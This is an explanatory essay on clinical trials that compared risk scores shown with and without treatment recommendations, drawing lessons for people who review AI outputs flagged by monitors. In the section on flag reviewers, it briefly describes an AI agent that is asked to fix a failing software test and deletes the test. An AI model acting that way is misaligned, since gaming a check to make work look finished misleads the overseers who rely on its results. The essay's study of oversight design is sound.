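# Risk scores shown without recommendations: what clinical trials tell us about human reviewers of AI outputs

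## Risk scores, recommendations and the people who act on them

A risk score is a model's estimate, given as a number or category, of how likely a bad outcome is in one case. Doctors use risk scores to identify patients who may have a heart attack, judges see them at bail hearings, and companies that run AI systems use them to select answers and actions for a person to review. In each setting, someone still has to decide what to do. The software's designer chooses whether that person sees the score alone or a recommended action, with or without the score. Medical researchers have tested both displays on doctors with real patients. People who oversee AI systems see a similar display, but the medical findings may not apply to them.

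### From patient data to a probability

A clinical prediction model forecasts a health outcome from facts available when the doctor needs the forecast. Efthimiou, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Developing clinical prediction models*, call these facts predictors. Developers take the records of past patients whose outcomes are known, find the weight for each predictor that best fits those outcomes, and then test the model, ideally on patients from somewhere else. Some models use the same arithmetic to estimate the chance that a patient already has a disease.

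Anaesthetists want to know which patients will feel sick or vomit after surgery so they can give preventive drugs beforehand. In *Evaluating the impact of prediction models*, Kappen, van Klei and colleagues (2018) list the weights of a small model they adapted to predict this at their hospital in Utrecht. To calculate a patient's risk, the model uses a sum that starts at 0.12 and falls by 0.017 for every year of age. The sum rises by 0.36 for a woman, 0.60 for a history of motion sickness or of sickness after surgery, 0.48 for abdominal or middle ear surgery and 0.35 for an inhaled anaesthetic. It falls by 0.50 for a current smoker and 1.16 for a patient who goes home the same day. A standard formula, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), then turns the sum s into a probability between 0 and 1.

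A 40-year-old woman who does not smoke, gets carsick, and is staying in hospital for abdominal surgery under an inhaled anaesthetic has a sum of 1.23 and a risk of 77%. A 60-year-old male smoker with no history of motion sickness, having minor surgery as a day patient under an intravenous anaesthetic, has a sum of −2.56 and a risk of 7%.

The formula has seven inputs, but the anaesthetist knows much more about the patient. Kappen and colleagues mention expected opioid use, which raises the risk of sickness but is not in the model, and other illnesses that make particular anti-sickness drugs dangerous. Outside information means relevant facts that the person has and the model did not use.

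### Calibration and base rates

A risk model is well calibrated when its predicted risks match how often the outcome occurs. For example, about 30 of every 100 patients scored at 30% have the bad outcome. Calibration doesn't measure how well the model separates high-risk patients from low-risk ones. A model that gave every patient the hospital's average risk would be well calibrated but wouldn't help clinicians choose whom to treat.

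Poor calibration causes harm when someone acts on the score. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two British models of heart disease risk that ranked patients by risk about equally well. One was well calibrated and the other overestimated risk. If doctors had treated every man aged 35 to 74 with a score of 20% or more, they would have treated 110 men per thousand using the calibrated model and 206 per thousand using the other.

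A common cause of inaccurate risk scores is a change in the base rate, the share of all cases that are actually bad. If 5 of every 1,000 messages contain a threat, the base rate is 0.5%. A model developed in a university hospital full of severe cases will tend to overstate the risk in a regional hospital where the disease is rarer.

The reliability of a warning also depends on the base rate, which here is the share of outputs that are bad. Suppose a detector catches 90% of an AI system's bad outputs and wrongly marks 5% of good ones. If 20% of outputs are bad, about 82% of the marked ones will be bad. If 1% are bad, the figure drops to about 15%, and a reviewer checking the marked outputs will mostly be reading harmless material.

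### Three ways to show the same number

The anaesthetist whose patient had a 77% risk saw only "77%" on the screen. This is a score-only display, which the clinical literature calls "assistive". A display with a recommendation, which the literature calls "directive", could show "give two drugs", with or without the percentage. Kappen and colleagues note that the score-only format leaves doctors more room to combine the prediction with their own judgment.

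A flag falls between a bare risk score and a recommendation. It marks a case as having passed a level of risk that someone has decided is high, but it doesn't recommend an action. In a hospital example from INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do*, an alert draws the doctor's attention to worsening vital signs but leaves the diagnosis and treatment to the doctor.

American regulators have had trouble applying these borders in practice. Some decision-support software for doctors is exempt from regulation as a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) reserves that exemption for software that informs a professional's judgment without replacing or directing it. The agency's 2022 guidance had stated that a risk score for a specific disease fell outside the exemption. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) note in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*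 that the agency deleted that statement in January 2026. The agency now does not intend to enforce the device rules against some software that predicts future heart trouble from ordinary clinical facts. Software that predicts heart trouble within the next 24 hours still gets full oversight. That caution seems reasonable, since a high enough score for the next day comes close to an instruction even without a recommended action.

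### The action threshold

Turning a risk score into a recommendation also requires an action threshold, the risk above which acting is better, on average, than not acting.

Let p be the probability that the case is bad. Let C be the cost of a needless action, meaning how much worse off everyone is when someone acts on a case that was fine. Let M be the cost of a missed case, meaning how much worse it is to leave a bad case alone than to act on it. Acting goes to waste with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p)C. Not acting does harm with probability p, so its expected cost is pM. Acting is the cheaper choice when

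(1 − p)C < pM.

Adding pC to both sides gives C < p(C + M), and so

p > C/(C + M).

With C = 1 and M = 3, the threshold is 1/4, or 25%. If 100 cases each have a 30% risk, acting on all of them wastes 70 actions, at a cost of 70, while leaving them all alone misses 30 bad cases, at a cost of 90, so acting is better. At a 20% risk, acting costs 80 and leaving them alone costs 60, so leaving them alone is better.

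Pauker and Kassirer brought this reasoning into medicine with *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) restates their threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. This is the same formula as before, with B in place of M and H in place of C. It sets a standard for decisions and does not describe how doctors behave. Djulbegovic and colleagues report that its thresholds often look implausible compared with the ones doctors use.

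The formula can also be used to work out the values behind a threshold. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) explains that a doctor who orders a prostate biopsy at a cancer risk of 10% is treating a missed cancer as nine times worse than a needless biopsy. A patient with young children may want a lower threshold than an older man who dreads the procedure. The guide adds that without any threshold, a doctor can't use a model's risk estimate of 40% to make a decision, because nobody knows whether 40% is high or low.

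The threshold also depends on how well the action works. Vickers and colleagues imagine a drug that prevents one heart attack in ten and causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of the people who take it. Measured in heart attacks, C is 0.01 and M is 0.10 − 0.01 = 0.09, which puts the threshold at 10%. If the drug prevented two attacks in ten, the threshold would fall to 5% with no change in the patient or the score.

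NICE, which issues treatment guidelines for the health service in England, tells doctors to calculate a patient's ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke with a tool called QRISK3, and to offer a statin if the risk is 10% or more. It also tells them not to rule out a statin below 10% if an informed patient wants one, or if the doctor suspects the score is too low. NICE says risk tools may underestimate risk for some groups, including people with autoimmune disorders and people who have recently stopped smoking.

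Those two grounds for departure differ in kind. Recent smoking is outside information about the risk, so it changes p. A patient's strong preference changes C or M, and even a doctor who had every fact in the model might still need to ask about it. A score-only display leaves both judgments to the person. When a system gives a recommendation, the designer has already fixed C and M for everyone, usually without showing them.

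Pauker and Kassirer also allowed for a third choice besides treating and doing nothing, which is to test first. This gives two risk thresholds. Above the lower one, a test is worthwhile, and above the higher one, the doctor should treat without waiting for a test. The threshold for flagging something for human review resembles the lower one, and it can be very low. If missing a disaster is 1,000 times as bad as having to do a review, and a review reliably catches the disaster, then anything with a risk above about 0.1% is worth reviewing. Most of what such a system flags could therefore be harmless even when the system is working as intended.

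### Overrides and reliance

An override is a decision that departs from the model's recommendation or from what its score implies, such as when the screen reads "give two drugs" and the anaesthetist gives none. Overrides are easy to count when there is a recommendation, but identifying one from a score alone requires a threshold. An anaesthetist who sees a risk of 30% and does nothing has overridden the score if the threshold is 25%, but not if it is 40%.

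Over-reliance is following the model when it is wrong, as when a reviewer releases a harmful answer because the model recommended it. Under-reliance is failing to use the model when it is right, as when a radiologist dismisses a correct warning of a brain bleed. Reducing one can increase the other. For example, a reviewer who rejects every recommendation never over-relies on the model, but also rejects all its correct recommendations.

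A yes-or-no output can be wrong about a single case, but a probability is harder to judge. If a patient with a score of 10% falls ill, that does not make the score wrong, because one in ten such patients should fall ill. To show that a probability is off, someone needs a series of similar cases or a fact that the model left out.

### Three kinds of reviewer

Here, a reviewer is a person who decides what to do about an AI system's output, or about a case that an AI system has scored. Laws increasingly require such people. For example, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as deliberate human activity to reduce the risks of using an AI system, in which people monitor the system and step in when needed. This definition covers jobs with little in common, three of which need separate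 names.

**Case reviewers** act on a score about a person. A judge deciding on bail sees an estimate of the chance that the defendant will miss the court date. A child protection worker sees a score for the family in a phone report and decides whether to send an investigator. These reviewers are the most like doctors, because the outcome lies in the future and they can often get information the model never used by talking to someone or reading a file. They may also never learn whether they were right. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, for example, no one can observe whether the defendant would have come to court.

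**Answer checkers** decide whether an AI system's answer is correct. For example, a programmer reads code written by a model, or a lawyer looks up the cases cited in a draft. Any score shown is usually an estimate of the system's confidence in its answer. Whether the answer is correct is often already settled, and a checker with enough time and skill could work it out without the system.

**Flag reviewers** look at outputs or actions picked out by a monitor, a model that scores what another AI system produces or does. Suppose a company asks an AI agent to fix a failing software test and the agent deletes the test. The monitor scores this as suspicious, and a flag reviewer has to allow the change, block it or escalate it. The reviewer may have no information beyond the record that the monitor has already scored.

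### The question

Anaesthetists in Utrecht used a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery, both with risk scores alone and with a recommendation added. Their patients did better only when a recommendation came with the score. This seems to favour adding recommendations to the scores shown to human reviewers of AI outputs, but the clinical evidence may not apply to them.

One view is that a score needs a recommendation, because busy people given only a number have to work out what to do themselves and often will not. Another is that a recommendation passes on the model's errors, because people tend to accept a ready-made decision whether or not it is right. A third is that the comparison with medicine fails when the reviewer has no outside information, because the reason to leave a decision to doctors is that they can add something the model did not have.

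## The view that a score needs a recommendation: the Utrecht anaesthesia studies

The best evidence that a score needs a recommendation comes from two studies in the anaesthesia department of the University Medical Center Utrecht. Kappen and colleagues, who ran both, knew of no earlier study that compared scores shown with and without a recommendation using the same model in the same setting.

### A model of middling accuracy

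The model is the seven-input formula that put a 40-year-old woman's risk of sickness after abdominal surgery at 77%. Its developers built it at another Dutch university hospital, using data from inpatients only. In Utrecht, its high scores were too high and its low scores too low. The Utrecht team largely corrected this by refitting the weights to local patients and adding a term for patients who go home the same day.

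Even after the update, the model separated patients only moderately well. When one patient fell sick and another did not, it gave the sick patient the higher score 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Some scores also depended on guesswork. The software calculated the risk during the operation, when nobody could ask the patient anything. For about a quarter of patients, the record had no entry on motion sickness or sickness after earlier surgery, so the software estimated that input from the rest of the record. The input affects the score enough that the woman with the 77% risk would score 65% if she had no history of carsickness.

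### The trial of the score alone

In a trial that ran from March 2006 to December 2007, researchers randomly assigned 79 anaesthetists either to see the score for their patients or to work as usual. They randomised doctors rather than patients because a doctor who saw scores for half of the patients might get better at guessing the risk of the other half.

The percentage stayed on the screen throughout the operation. Doctors who saw it also attended training on how the model worked and how effective the preventive drugs were. After a year, each doctor got an email with the rate of sickness among their own patients, the rate for the whole hospital and the amount of preventive medicine they had given. Nobody told them how many drugs to give at a particular risk.

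The anaesthetists could choose among four ways to prevent nausea and vomiting: the drugs ondansetron, droperidol and dexamethasone, and an intravenous anaesthetic instead of an inhaled one. Research nurses asked patients about these symptoms several times in the first 24 hours. A patient counted as sick if they had any nausea or vomiting, or were given a drug to relieve either.

Six of the doctors treated no patients and 16 treated fewer than 50, too few to analyse. That left 57 doctors and 11,613 patients. Among patients whose doctors saw the score, 41% were sick, compared with 43% under usual care. After adjusting for the patients' predicted risk, the odds ratio was 0.97. The odds are the chance of being sick divided by the chance of not being sick, and an odds ratio of 1 means no difference between the groups. The 95% confidence interval, a range of values that fit the data reasonably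 well, ran from 0.87 to 1.10. Counting only serious nausea or vomiting did not change the conclusion.

The doctors had responded to the score. They gave about 0.66 preventive measures per patient under usual care and 0.75 with the score, an increase of roughly 15%. The trial's main estimate for these measures was a rate ratio of 2.0, with an interval from 1.6 to 2.4. That estimate comes from a regression in which the effect of seeing the score varies with the patient's risk, so it doesn't mean that the average number of measures doubled.

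The averages hide a shift from low-risk to high-risk patients. The researchers sorted patients into ten groups of equal size by predicted risk. Four of the ten, evenly spaced from the lowest risk to the highest, look like this:

| Predicted risk | Measures per patient, usual care | Measures per patient, with score | Sick, usual care | Sick, with score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6–18% | 0.26 | 0.20 | 18% | 20% |
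| 30–33% | 0.57 | 0.59 | 29% | 31% |
| 42–47% | 0.66 | 0.85 | 44% | 44% |
| 59–81% | 1.02 | 1.51 | 69% | 68% |

(The figures for sickness cover the 70% of patients with complete follow-up.)

The score moved doctors' decisions in the right direction, but it did not change how many patients were sick. Doctors who saw it gave a little less anti-nausea medication to patients who probably didn't need it and noticeably more to those who probably did.

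### Why better decisions did not help

One explanation is that doctors hadn't changed their decisions enough. The woman with the 77% risk belongs in the bottom row of the table. Even when doctors saw the score, 12% of patients in that row got no preventive measure and another 36% got only one. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Management of post-operative nausea and vomiting in adults* reports later guidelines that advise two or more measures for any adult at risk.

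The researchers planned the trial assuming that each drug would cut a patient's risk of sickness by 25%. At that rate, an extra 0.09 measures per patient would lower a 43% rate of sickness by about one percentage point. They had designed the trial to detect a fall of ten points, because they expected doctors to give high-risk patients more than one extra drug. Kappen and colleagues later wrote that, in retrospect, they could have expected their results. They now advise researchers to estimate a model's likely effect on decisions and outcomes before paying for a large trial.

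The bottom row of the table fits less well. Patients there got about half a measure more when their doctors saw the score, which should have cut sickness from 69% to about 60%, but it fell only to 68%. Only about 860 patients in that row had complete follow-up, so chance could explain part of the shortfall, but the drugs may also have worked less well in ordinary practice than in earlier trials. Those trials often enrolled narrow high-risk groups, such as women having keyhole surgery, while the Utrecht trial enrolled nearly all adults having planned operations under general anaesthetic. One senior anaesthetist complained that "it did not change a thing" after giving more preventive drugs during the trial.

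The model may also have added little to doctors' own judgement. Doctors who saw no scores already gave the riskiest tenth of patients about four times as many preventive measures as the safest tenth, and the model, which separated patients only moderately well, had to improve on that.

### Adding a recommendation

The team then reintroduced the model with a suggested treatment beside the percentage, based largely on international guidelines. *Impact of adding therapeutic recommendations to risk assessments from a prediction model* (2015) compares a period of usual care with a later period in which anaesthetists saw the recommendation. The two periods included 1,483 inpatients in total, all having planned surgery.

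This time patients did better. Anaesthetists gave 0.5 more drugs (interval 0.4 to 0.6) to patients at greater risk. The odds ratio for sickness was 0.60 (0.43 to 0.83) overall and 0.45 (0.28 to 0.72) in high-risk patients.

If 43% of patients would otherwise have been sick, as in the trial's usual-care group, an odds ratio of 0.60 lowers the rate to about 31%, or 12 fewer sick patients in every hundred. With the score alone, which had an odds ratio of 0.97, there would be less than one fewer. For patients who start at 69%, like the riskiest tenth in the trial, an odds ratio of 0.45 lowers the rate to about 50%. These figures are illustrations, because the second study took only inpatients, who probably had a higher rate of sickness to begin with.

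In 2018 Kappen and colleagues pooled the two studies in a single regression that accounted for each patient's predicted risk. The display with a recommendation had the larger effect on both the drugs doctors gave and how many patients were sick. Supporters of recommendations could hardly ask for a more favourable result, because the model, the hospital and most of the senior doctors were the same in both studies.

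### Why a percentage is hard to use

As the trial of the score alone ended, Kappen, van Loon and colleagues asked the doctors what they had done with the number. They interviewed eight of them for between 20 minutes and an hour, then surveyed all 57 doctors from the analysis, of whom 53 replied. *Barriers and facilitators perceived by physicians when using prediction models in practice* (2016) reports the results.

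Most of the doctors interviewed had no set procedure for deciding on preventive drugs. They knew some risk factors, looked at the patient and formed an impression. One trainee said, "But in my mind, I am not actually calculating the risk."

A percentage is hard to use in a decision of that sort. The anaesthetist has to compare 77% with their own impression of the patient, remember how much each drug helps, weigh the side effects and decide how many drugs to give, while looking after an unconscious patient. Kappen and colleagues describe this as a switch from fast, intuitive thinking to slow, deliberate thinking. A recommendation spares the doctor most of that deliberation. *Prediction Models and Decision Support*, a 2015 doctoral thesis on the Utrecht studies, adds that software can make a decision harder when the doctor cannot easily interpret its output in the context of the case.

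Doctors who had seen the scores said they used them but couldn't explain how. One had relied on the percentages for a while to decide whether to give a drug, then gradually stopped and could not say why. Another sometimes noticed only at the end of an operation that the risk had been high.

Sickness was also a low priority for the anaesthetists. A senior anaesthetist compared it to feeling ill on a bumpy bus ride, which is unpleasant but part of the trip. Another, who worked without scores, guessed that perhaps one patient in ten was affected, when the true figure for the usual-care group was 43%.

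When the doctors joined the trial, each stated an action threshold, the risk at which they would start giving preventive drugs. The median was 30%. By the threshold formula, a doctor who acts at 30% treats a missed case as a little over twice as bad as a needless drug. Among the doctors who later saw scores, the middle half of the answers ranged from 20% to 50%.

Yet when those doctors saw a score between 47% and 52%, they gave 32% of the patients no preventive measure. Some of these patients probably had good reasons to go without, and some of the doctors had high thresholds, but a third is still a lot. It looks as though many doctors saw a score above their own threshold and did not connect the two, as supporters of recommendations would predict.

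Reluctance to treat doesn't seem to explain the gap. The survey ranked doctors by how strongly they favoured preventing sickness. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, those who favoured it more had not given more drugs during the trial.

The evidence that doctors wanted a recommendation is weaker. Those interviewed after working with scores expected they would usually follow a recommendation. Those who had worked without scores saw a percentage mainly as a reminder and did not think a recommendation would add much. The survey showed a similar split, but the researchers made that comparison only after the interviews had suggested it, and answers to the survey questions about attitudes to prediction models had low consistency. All the doctors were also looking back on a trial that had just ended.

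Kappen and colleagues call their explanation plausible but not definitive. They also couldn't tell whether the doctors found it too much work to combine the score with their own experience or didn't know how. A recommendation is an obvious remedy if the problem is too much work. Better training might work as well if the doctors didn't know how, although the sessions during the trial evidently weren't enough.

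The explanation also has limits. In 2018 Kappen and colleagues noted that a bare probability may take little extra effort to use where people already decide in terms of probabilities. Someone who sets insurance premiums might be satisfied with a number. A reviewer who has to get through several hundred flagged agent actions in a day seems closer to the anaesthetist. A score of 0.3 doesn't much help someone who has to decide quickly whether to allow, block or escalate an action and has never worked out which scores should lead to which response.

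### What the doctors knew and the model did not

The anaesthetists also complained that the model estimated the risk of sickness but didn't account for the drugs' side effects, a problem that adding a recommendation wouldn't obviously solve. Dexamethasone can raise blood sugar, which matters for patients with diabetes, and one of the doctors worried that it could lead to wound infections. Some anti-sickness drugs can disturb the heart's rhythm.

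Doctors also had outside information about the risk itself, not only about opioids. They could see who was frightened, and one said that a very anxious young woman about to have keyhole surgery was almost certain to be sick. Another wanted to know which factors had produced a particular score, because the right treatment depends on the cause.

Such facts make overrides hard to judge. If the screen recommends two drugs for the woman with the 77% risk and the anaesthetist gives one, an observer can't tell from the override alone whether the anaesthetist made a mistake or knew that the woman has diabetes.

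A doctor also has to know what is already in the score to use outside information well. An anaesthetist who doesn't realise that the 77% already accounts for the woman's carsickness may count it twice. Kappen and colleagues recommend telling doctors which predictors the model uses and why, and warn that a model that stays a black box may do more harm than good.

Some of the variation between doctors came from their opinions of a drug rather than knowledge of the patient. One senior anaesthetist refused to give dexamethasone preventively, citing its side effects and doubting that it worked. Another always gave it to patients with a history of sickness, found that it worked very well and saw few side effects. The two doctors can't both be right about the drug in general, and a patient's treatment should not depend on which of them is on duty. A recommendation based on trials of the drugs could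 reduce that kind of variation and still allow an exception for the diabetic patient. The doctors seemed open to this, provided they kept the final decision. One had nothing against a recommendation "as long as it does not become compulsory".

*Prediction Models and Decision Support* expects doctors and software together to make better decisions than either would alone. That may be right, but the Utrecht studies can't confirm it, because neither included a group of patients who always got the treatment the model implied. The doctors' overrides may have protected some patients from side effects, but following every recommendation might have prevented more sickness.

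### What else changed between the two studies

The trial of the score alone is strong evidence because doctors were randomly assigned to see the score or not. The second study, which tested recommendations, had a weaker design because all the patients in the first period got usual care and all those in the second had doctors who saw recommendations. Any other improvement in the hospital between the two periods would therefore look like a benefit of the recommendations.

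The studies also had different patients. About a third of those in the trial went home the same day, which sharply lowers the risk of sickness, while the second study had only inpatients and so probably more sickness to prevent. The pooled regression can adjust for predicted risk, but it can't make up for the missing randomisation.

Of the 42 senior anaesthetists who treated patients in the second study, 34 had taken part in the earlier trial and received its results. Kappen and colleagues accept that this may have led them to give more preventive drugs. That would exaggerate the benefit of the recommendation only if the effect was stronger in the study's later period. If the doctors had already changed their habits before the study began, usual care would have improved too, and the measured benefit would have been smaller.

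The researchers' main reply is that doctors increased treatment most for the patients with the highest predicted risk, and sickness fell most among those patients. A general drift towards giving more drugs should have increased treatment for low-risk patients as well.

This is good evidence against a general drift, but weaker evidence against the idea that doctors had started paying more attention to sickness. Anaesthetists in the trial's usual-care group, who saw no scores, already gave more drugs to patients at higher risk. If the whole department had become keener on prevention, the extra drugs would probably also have gone mostly to those patients. The score alone had also shifted treatment towards high-risk patients, so the pattern can't show that the recommendation, rather than the percentage beside it, was responsible.

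The size of the benefit is slightly puzzling as well. If each drug cuts the risk of sickness by 25%, an average of half a drug more per patient should lower a 43% rate to about 37%, but the odds ratio of 0.60 implies 31%. The confidence interval runs from 24% to 39%, so the figures don't conflict. But patients in the riskiest tenth of the trial also got about half a measure more on average, and they were hardly any better off. Perhaps the recommendations led doctors to choose better combinations of drugs, or perhaps something else in the hospital had improved. Kappen and colleagues say they could not separate the effects of the model's accuracy, the doctors' decisions and the drugs themselves.

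The display in the second study also included a rule for how much treatment goes with how much risk, which doctors in the trial never had. The hospital could have taught that rule in the training sessions and left the percentage on the screen as it was. To find out whether the display itself matters, researchers would need to randomise doctors between a score with the rule taught in advance and a score with a recommendation for each patient, which the Utrecht studies did not do.

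The Utrecht recommendations may well have helped largely because they moved doctors towards more treatment where many high-risk patients were getting too little. *Impact of adding therapeutic recommendations to risk assessments from a prediction model* concludes that a hospital that wants to eliminate sickness after surgery must accept more liberal use of preventive drugs and set lower risk thresholds for its recommendations. A hospital could go some way towards that without a prediction model, by giving two drugs to nearly everyone. A rule that set the thresholds too high would have appeared on the same screen and saved doctors the same effort, but it would have recommended less treatment. One senior anaesthetist expected that following the recommendations would become a habit, and that once they had been shown to work "you would be a fool not to follow" them.

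## The view that a recommendation passes on the model's errors

A doctor who gets into the habit of following recommendations will follow the bad ones too. An anaesthetist who sees only a percentage has to interpret it, which gives them a chance to notice that the score is wrong. A recommendation makes that interpretation unnecessary. On this view, a person who is there to catch errors should see a description of the case and no instruction.

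A description also leaves more of the value judgements to the person. But *Owning Decisions*, a philosophical paper on decision-support software, points out that descriptions aren't neutral either. A flag for "risk of violence", for example, depends on how much risk someone decided was worth mentioning.

According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, researchers first described automation bias in aviation. It is a form of over-reliance in which people accept automated advice and disregard contrary information. The review recounts an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was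 right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% and 19.8% correctly.

People also over-relied on AI in a fact-checking experiment at Google DeepMind, so the concern isn't limited to doctors. But evidence that people follow wrong recommendations doesn't establish that a description would be safer, which would take an experiment that gives the same bad advice both as a recommendation and as a description.

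### The crisis hotline experiment

Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, ran such an experiment online with 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency. For each call, participants had to either send medical help or call the police, and were told to call the police only if the man might turn violent.

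Participants read the same summary, except that the researchers randomly varied whether the man was white or African-American and whether the summary indicated that he was Muslim or left out his religion.

A baseline group of 102 clinicians and 108 non-experts got no advice. The other four groups, each with 79 to 90 clinicians and 94 to 114 non-experts, got advice from GPT-2, an early language model. For two of these groups, the researchers had used only 2,000 short example sentences to train the model to suggest calling the police much more often for African-American and Muslim men.

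The advice came either as a recommendation ("our model thinks you should call for police help") or as a flag ("our model has flagged this call for risk of violence"). When the model favoured medical help, participants in the flag groups saw no flag.

The table gives odds ratios for calling the police, with 95% intervals. A ratio above 1 means participants were more likely to call the police for African-American men than for white men, or for Muslim men than for men whose religion the summary didn't mention.

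| Advice | Clinicians, African-American men | Clinicians, Muslim men | Non-experts, African-American men | Non-experts, Muslim men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 (0.60–1.17) | 0.85 (0.60–1.20) | 1.10 (0.81–1.50) | 0.73 (0.53–1.01) |
| Unbiased recommendation | 0.72 (0.50–1.04) | 0.98 (0.67–1.44) | 0.89 (0.66–1.20) | 1.07 (0.79–1.46) |
| Biased recommendation | 1.54 (1.06–2.25) | 1.49 (1.01–2.21) | 1.55 (1.13–2.11) | 1.72 (1.24–2.38) |
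| Unbiased flag | 0.99 (0.69–1.41) | 1.01 (0.70–1.47) | 1.14 (0.82–1.58) | 0.78 (0.56–1.10) |
| Biased flag | 1.12 (0.76–1.65) | 0.79 (0.53–1.18) | 1.02 (0.73–1.42) | 0.83 (0.58–1.17) |

Only the biased recommendations produced a clear disparity, and clinical training did little to prevent it. At an odds ratio of 1.54, a clinician who would call the police on 30% of white men would call them on about 40% of African-American men in the same situation.

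The contrast between recommendations and flags is clearer for Muslim men than for African-American men. When clinicians saw biased flags, the interval for African-American men extended to 1.65, so it included the 1.54 found with biased recommendations.

### Protected judgement or an ignored flag

Adam and colleagues conclude that flags left people enough leeway to correct for the model's faults. But a model's bias can affect a decision only if the advice changes that decision. Participants who saw the biased flags made decisions similar to those of the baseline group, which is also what we would expect if they had ignored the flags.

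The two groups with an unbiased model help here, because they show whether people used a flag when there was less reason to reject it. Adam and colleagues estimated how much the model's advice to call the police raised the odds that a participant would do so:

| Advice to call the police | Clinicians | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased recommendation | 2.74 (1.76–4.25) | 2.87 (1.95–4.21) |
| Biased recommendation | 2.82 (1.81–4.40) | 3.82 (2.66–5.48) |
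| Unbiased flag | 1.57 (1.04–2.38) | 1.18 (0.80–1.73) |
| Biased flag | 0.87 (0.57–1.33) | 0.99 (0.69–1.43) |

The figures for recommendations are what critics would predict. Clinicians followed the biased model about as readily as the unbiased one.

The results for flags give this view less support. Non-experts hardly responded to a flag from either model, so the simplest explanation is that they ignored it. They avoided the biased model's errors, but they would also have avoided them if they had seen no model output.

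Clinicians responded to the unbiased flag, with an odds ratio of 1.57. At that ratio, a clinician who would otherwise call the police 30% of the time would do so about 40% of the time, compared with 54% after an unbiased recommendation. Clinicians did not respond to the biased flag, which suggests that they used good flags and discounted bad ones. This is the experiment's best evidence that flags protect clinicians' judgement.

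This evidence is weak, though. The interval for the unbiased flag starts at 1.04, barely above no effect. A rough comparison puts the unbiased flag's effect at 1.8 times the biased flag's, with an interval from about 1.0 to 3.3, so the difference between them is also borderline.

Clinicians may also have discounted the biased flags without noticing the bias. With only eight calls each, few participants could have worked out which men the model was biased against. The biased model recommended calling the police more often, and Adam and colleagues think this may have struck clinicians as unreasonable. Someone who discounts a model's flags because there are too many will also ignore the correct ones.

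Ignoring the flags also looked good because participants made unbiased decisions without advice. If they had been prejudiced, ignoring an unbiased flag would have left the prejudice in place. The researchers can't rule out that some participants were prejudiced. The summaries stated the man's identity, and a name or an accent might have brought out biases that a plain statement did not.

The experiment didn't test a numerical score either. Adam and colleagues consider risk scores similar to flags because neither recommends an action, but a flag looks the same whether the estimated risk is 55% or 95%, and someone who ignores a flag might still react to "95%". The calls were also written vignettes, so a wrong choice put nobody in danger, and participants knew only what was in the call summary, which the model had also processed.

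### Counting both kinds of mistake

To tell whether a display informs people and leaves their judgement intact or whether they ignore it, researchers can have them decide before they see the advice and again afterwards. They can then measure how often people who were wrong adopt correct advice, and how often people who were right resist wrong advice. Resistance will be high in both cases, but adoption will be high if the display informs people and low if they ignore it.

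Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured both. They had 46 physicians answer questions about skin disease, then showed them an AI system's answer with the sources it cited. The physicians rated whether each source supported the answer and could then change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They adopted correct advice in 64.3% of the cases where they had been wrong, and resisted wrong advice in 64.6% of the cases where they had been right.

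The average rates combine very different results, depending on whether physicians thought the sources supported the AI's answer. When they thought none did, adoption was 34% and resistance 92%, which is close to ignoring the AI. When they thought at least one did, adoption was 76.9% and resistance 34.8%. Apparent support from a source therefore seems to have made both correct and wrong advice more persuasive, as critics of recommendations would expect. However, the resistance figures are based on only 48 decisions, and the physicians judged the sources themselves, so those already half convinced by an answer may have judged its sources more generously.

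Making advice more persuasive can still be worth it. Suppose a fraction q of the advice is right, and a new display raises the rate at which people follow right advice by a and wrong advice by b. The change in the share of correct decisions is

qa − (1 − q)b,

which is positive when q > b/(a + b). *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) provides figures to put into this. It reports an experiment in which the AI was right in 75% of trials and the displays changed how often people followed it, but not how well they told right advice from wrong. Between two of the displays, the share of right advice that people followed rose from 67.8% to 77.4%, while the share of wrong advice that they overrode fell from 43.8% to 35.4%. In 100 decisions, that means about seven more correct ones and two more errors.

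The second display is better if every decision matters equally, but much worse if each added error does ten times as much harm as each added correct decision does good. The case against recommendations is therefore strongest where a person reviews the model's work mainly to prevent rare and serious mistakes. An average can also hide who the errors harm, and in the hotline experiment they harmed African-American and Muslim men.

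### Doctors who saw wrong advice on purpose

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on a 2025 trial in Pakistan that measured how deliberately wrong advice affects doctors. The 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with diagnostic recommendations from ChatGPT available. For a randomly chosen half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

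Physicians who got error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those who got flawed ones scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the whole gap came from the three cases with errors, the gap in those cases was about twice as large. Participants didn't have to use the advice, but about 70% consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

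The trial is strong evidence that training doesn't prevent over-reliance. It can't show whether a different display would, because the researchers didn't vary the display. It also had no group working without AI, so it can't show how the flawed advice compares with no advice.

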